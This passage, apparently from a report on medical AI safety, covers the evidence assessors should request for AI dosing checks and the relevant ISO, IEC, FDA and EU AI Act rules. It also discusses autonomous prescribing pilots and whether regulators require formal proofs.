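The hospital can also compare two independent counts. If the pharmacy supplied amiodarone to 300 patients and the rule identified only 40, the fault is obvious regardless of the number of alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) sought a systematic way to find and correct faulty alerts across a large healthcare system while keeping those that improve care.

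### What to ask for in the evidence file

An assessor can't judge a checking layer from a certificate that says "formally verified". They should ask the developer or hospital for a file with at least the following:

| Evidence | What it should contain | A reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Each way a patient could come to harm, and the rule or person that prevents it | The list includes overdoses but not untreated clots |
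| Source of each limit | The document, section, version and date, or the person who chose the limit | A threshold has no source |
| Specification | Each property in plain language and in formal notation | The same person wrote the rules and the properties |
| Proof results | Results for each property, assumptions, timeouts and the exact file checked | The installed table is a different version |
| Extraction accuracy | Error rates for each input, including errors that change the action | Only an overall average is available |
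| Override data | How often staff overrode each warning, why, and how many of those doses were dangerous | The file counts overrides without reviewing any |
| Version history | Every change, its owner, its tests and its release date | The model changed, but nobody repeated the tests |

The assessor should then pick a few released doses and trace each one back. For the woman with the clot, the assessor would find the laboratory result behind the clearance of 28.3, the row that allowed 60 mg once a day, the section of the label that supports that row, and the proof for that version of the table. This check would probably expose a file that is complete but describes software the hospital isn't running.

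### The standards for a safeguard that isn't AI

International standards call for evidence that a safeguard works, even if its code is simple. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them. They should prefer a safer design, then protective measures such as a checking layer, and then warnings and training. They must verify that each safeguard is in place and works, consider whether it creates new risks, such as unnecessary blocks, and keep collecting information after release. IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. As amended in 2015, it grades software from A to C according to the harm a failure could contribute to, with stricter requirements for the higher classes. It also requires control over versions, changes and components from outside suppliers. ISO/IEC TR 5469,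 a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly), covers the use of ordinary safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. It is guidance and sets no medical requirements. All three suggest testing whether the safeguard still works when the AI fails. A checking layer may fail this test if it gets its facts from the same model that proposes the dose, because one misreading can make both wrong.

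### When decision support is not a medical device in the US

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. It explains which software a 2016 law excludes from the definition of a device. The FDA applies four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
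2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An enoxaparin adviser for doctors could probably meet these criteria. A single creatinine result counts as medical information, unlike readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which count as a pattern. The FDA's examples of excluded software include software whose recommendations on a prescription drug follow its current label.

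For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works and how the developer validated it. The output should also show the facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. In the woman's case, the screen could show her weight, creatinine and clearance, the row that applied and a link to the label, all of which a doctor could check in a minute.

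A language model makes the review harder. The guidance accepts AI as a possible basis for recommendations, but the doctor needs enough information to judge them. In one example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and the developer discloses that the software was trained on 100,000 cases. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent or what most influenced the result.

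Urgency also affects whether software is regulated as a device, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can stay outside device regulation, but software that recommends an antidote for likely digoxin poisoning is a device.

Software that gives one specific instruction fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. This policy could cover row 4, which allows only 60 mg once a day for the woman. However, the policy only means that the FDA is choosing not to enforce the law, and the FDA could change it.

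Warnings about drug allergies can be excluded from device regulation, but a hard block is less clearly excluded because a doctor can't override it, so it arguably directs the doctor's judgement. The same table might therefore be regulated when used as a block but not as a warning, even though the block may protect patients better. A hospital should ask the FDA before relying on the exclusion for a hard block.

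The guidance also gives developers a legal reason to maintain their rules. It asks them to keep drug information up to date, display its source and give users a way to find the current version. A matrix that follows an old label could give wrong doses and weaken the case for excluding the software.

Software that advises patients or their carers is a medical device, whatever form its rules take. The FDA's examples include a program that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose.

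### Requirements for automated insulin controllers

The rules are stricter when software gives the drug itself. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses and commands an insulin pump. It puts these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets conditions for them. The classification began with a request from Tandem Diabetes Care for Control-IQ. According to FDA's product page, new controllers use the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

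The manufacturer needs clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, and a study showing that these people can operate the controller safely. It must also show that:

- every hazard has an adequate control, and the final design includes a validated version of each control
- treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor
- the controller keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits
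- it can receive software updates safely
- it stores its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections for later review.

The FDA can also require data collection after release to find rare harms. LLM-T1D, the insulin system from the section on limits, has been tested only in simulation, so it is far from meeting these conditions.

The condition on data outside the limits would catch an impossible glucose reading, but not a plausible but incorrect one. The regulation addresses that risk mainly by setting performance requirements for sensors and normally allowing only FDA-cleared sensors.

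### EU duties after the Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. Medical AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Under EU device law, this generally includes software that informs treatment decisions. The high-risk duties for such products now start on 2 August 2028.

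Providers will need a risk management system, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight and a quality management system. They also have to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The evidence file above would supply much, but not all, of this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

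The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health or property. A checking layer clearly has that purpose. A table of handwritten rules may not count as AI on its own, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But the Omnibus lists expert systems among the types of AI that assessors may cover, so the boundary isn't clear. A language model that extracts facts for the table counts as AI under any interpretation.

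EU lawmakers removed machinery from the products to which these duties apply directly but kept medical devices, so device makers have to follow both sets of rules. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, an association of the outside assessors, explains that a single procedure will cover both. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip duplicate duties. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

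Change control also affects when manufacturers must meet the new duties. A system lawfully sold before August 2028 can generally stay on sale without meeting them until the manufacturer makes a significant change to its design. Replacing the language model might well count as such a change, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old language model when a newer one would be safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

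### The dispute over autonomous prescribing

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescription pilots, but people disagree about whether it should review such software first.

The case for federal review starts with FDA guidance, which treats software that advises patients as a device. When software decides alone, no clinician reviews the basis for the decision. Federal review could apply the same standard in every state and require evidence before the first patient uses the system. Doctronic's early results, by contrast, came from its own physicians. The insulin rules show that the FDA can set workable conditions for software that acts without a doctor.

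Opponents can argue that renewing a prescription is part of practising medicine, which states regulate by licensing doctors and pharmacists. Many renewals are routine, and patients suffer when they run out of medicine. Federal review also takes time and money, and developers might have to repeat it when the model changes. A supervised pilot can be stopped quickly if something goes wrong, and it produces evidence about real patients while it runs.

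These positions are partly compatible, because a state can decide whether software may prescribe while the FDA decides whether the software is safe and effective. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require both kinds of permission. A state pilot may be enough for eight acne creams. The case for federal review is much stronger for apixaban, because a missing kidney result could contribute to a serious bleed. The FDA's decision not to intervene is not evidence that the software is safe.

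### Whether regulators require a formal proof

The FDA's decision-support guidance and insulin regulation don't require a formal proof of clinical rules, and neither do the AI Act, ISO 14971 or IEC 62304. A regulator elsewhere might, but that would be unusual. The insulin regulation requires "robust software validation testing" to guard against hidden software flaws, but lets the manufacturer choose the methods. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends formal methods for software with the most demanding safety requirements, so there is a precedent outside medicine.

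A hospital or manufacturer can submit a proof as evidence that a safeguard meets its specification. An assessor can repeat the proof in seconds, and it can replace much of the testing of the table itself. The insulin regulation would still require clinical data and a study of how people use the controller.
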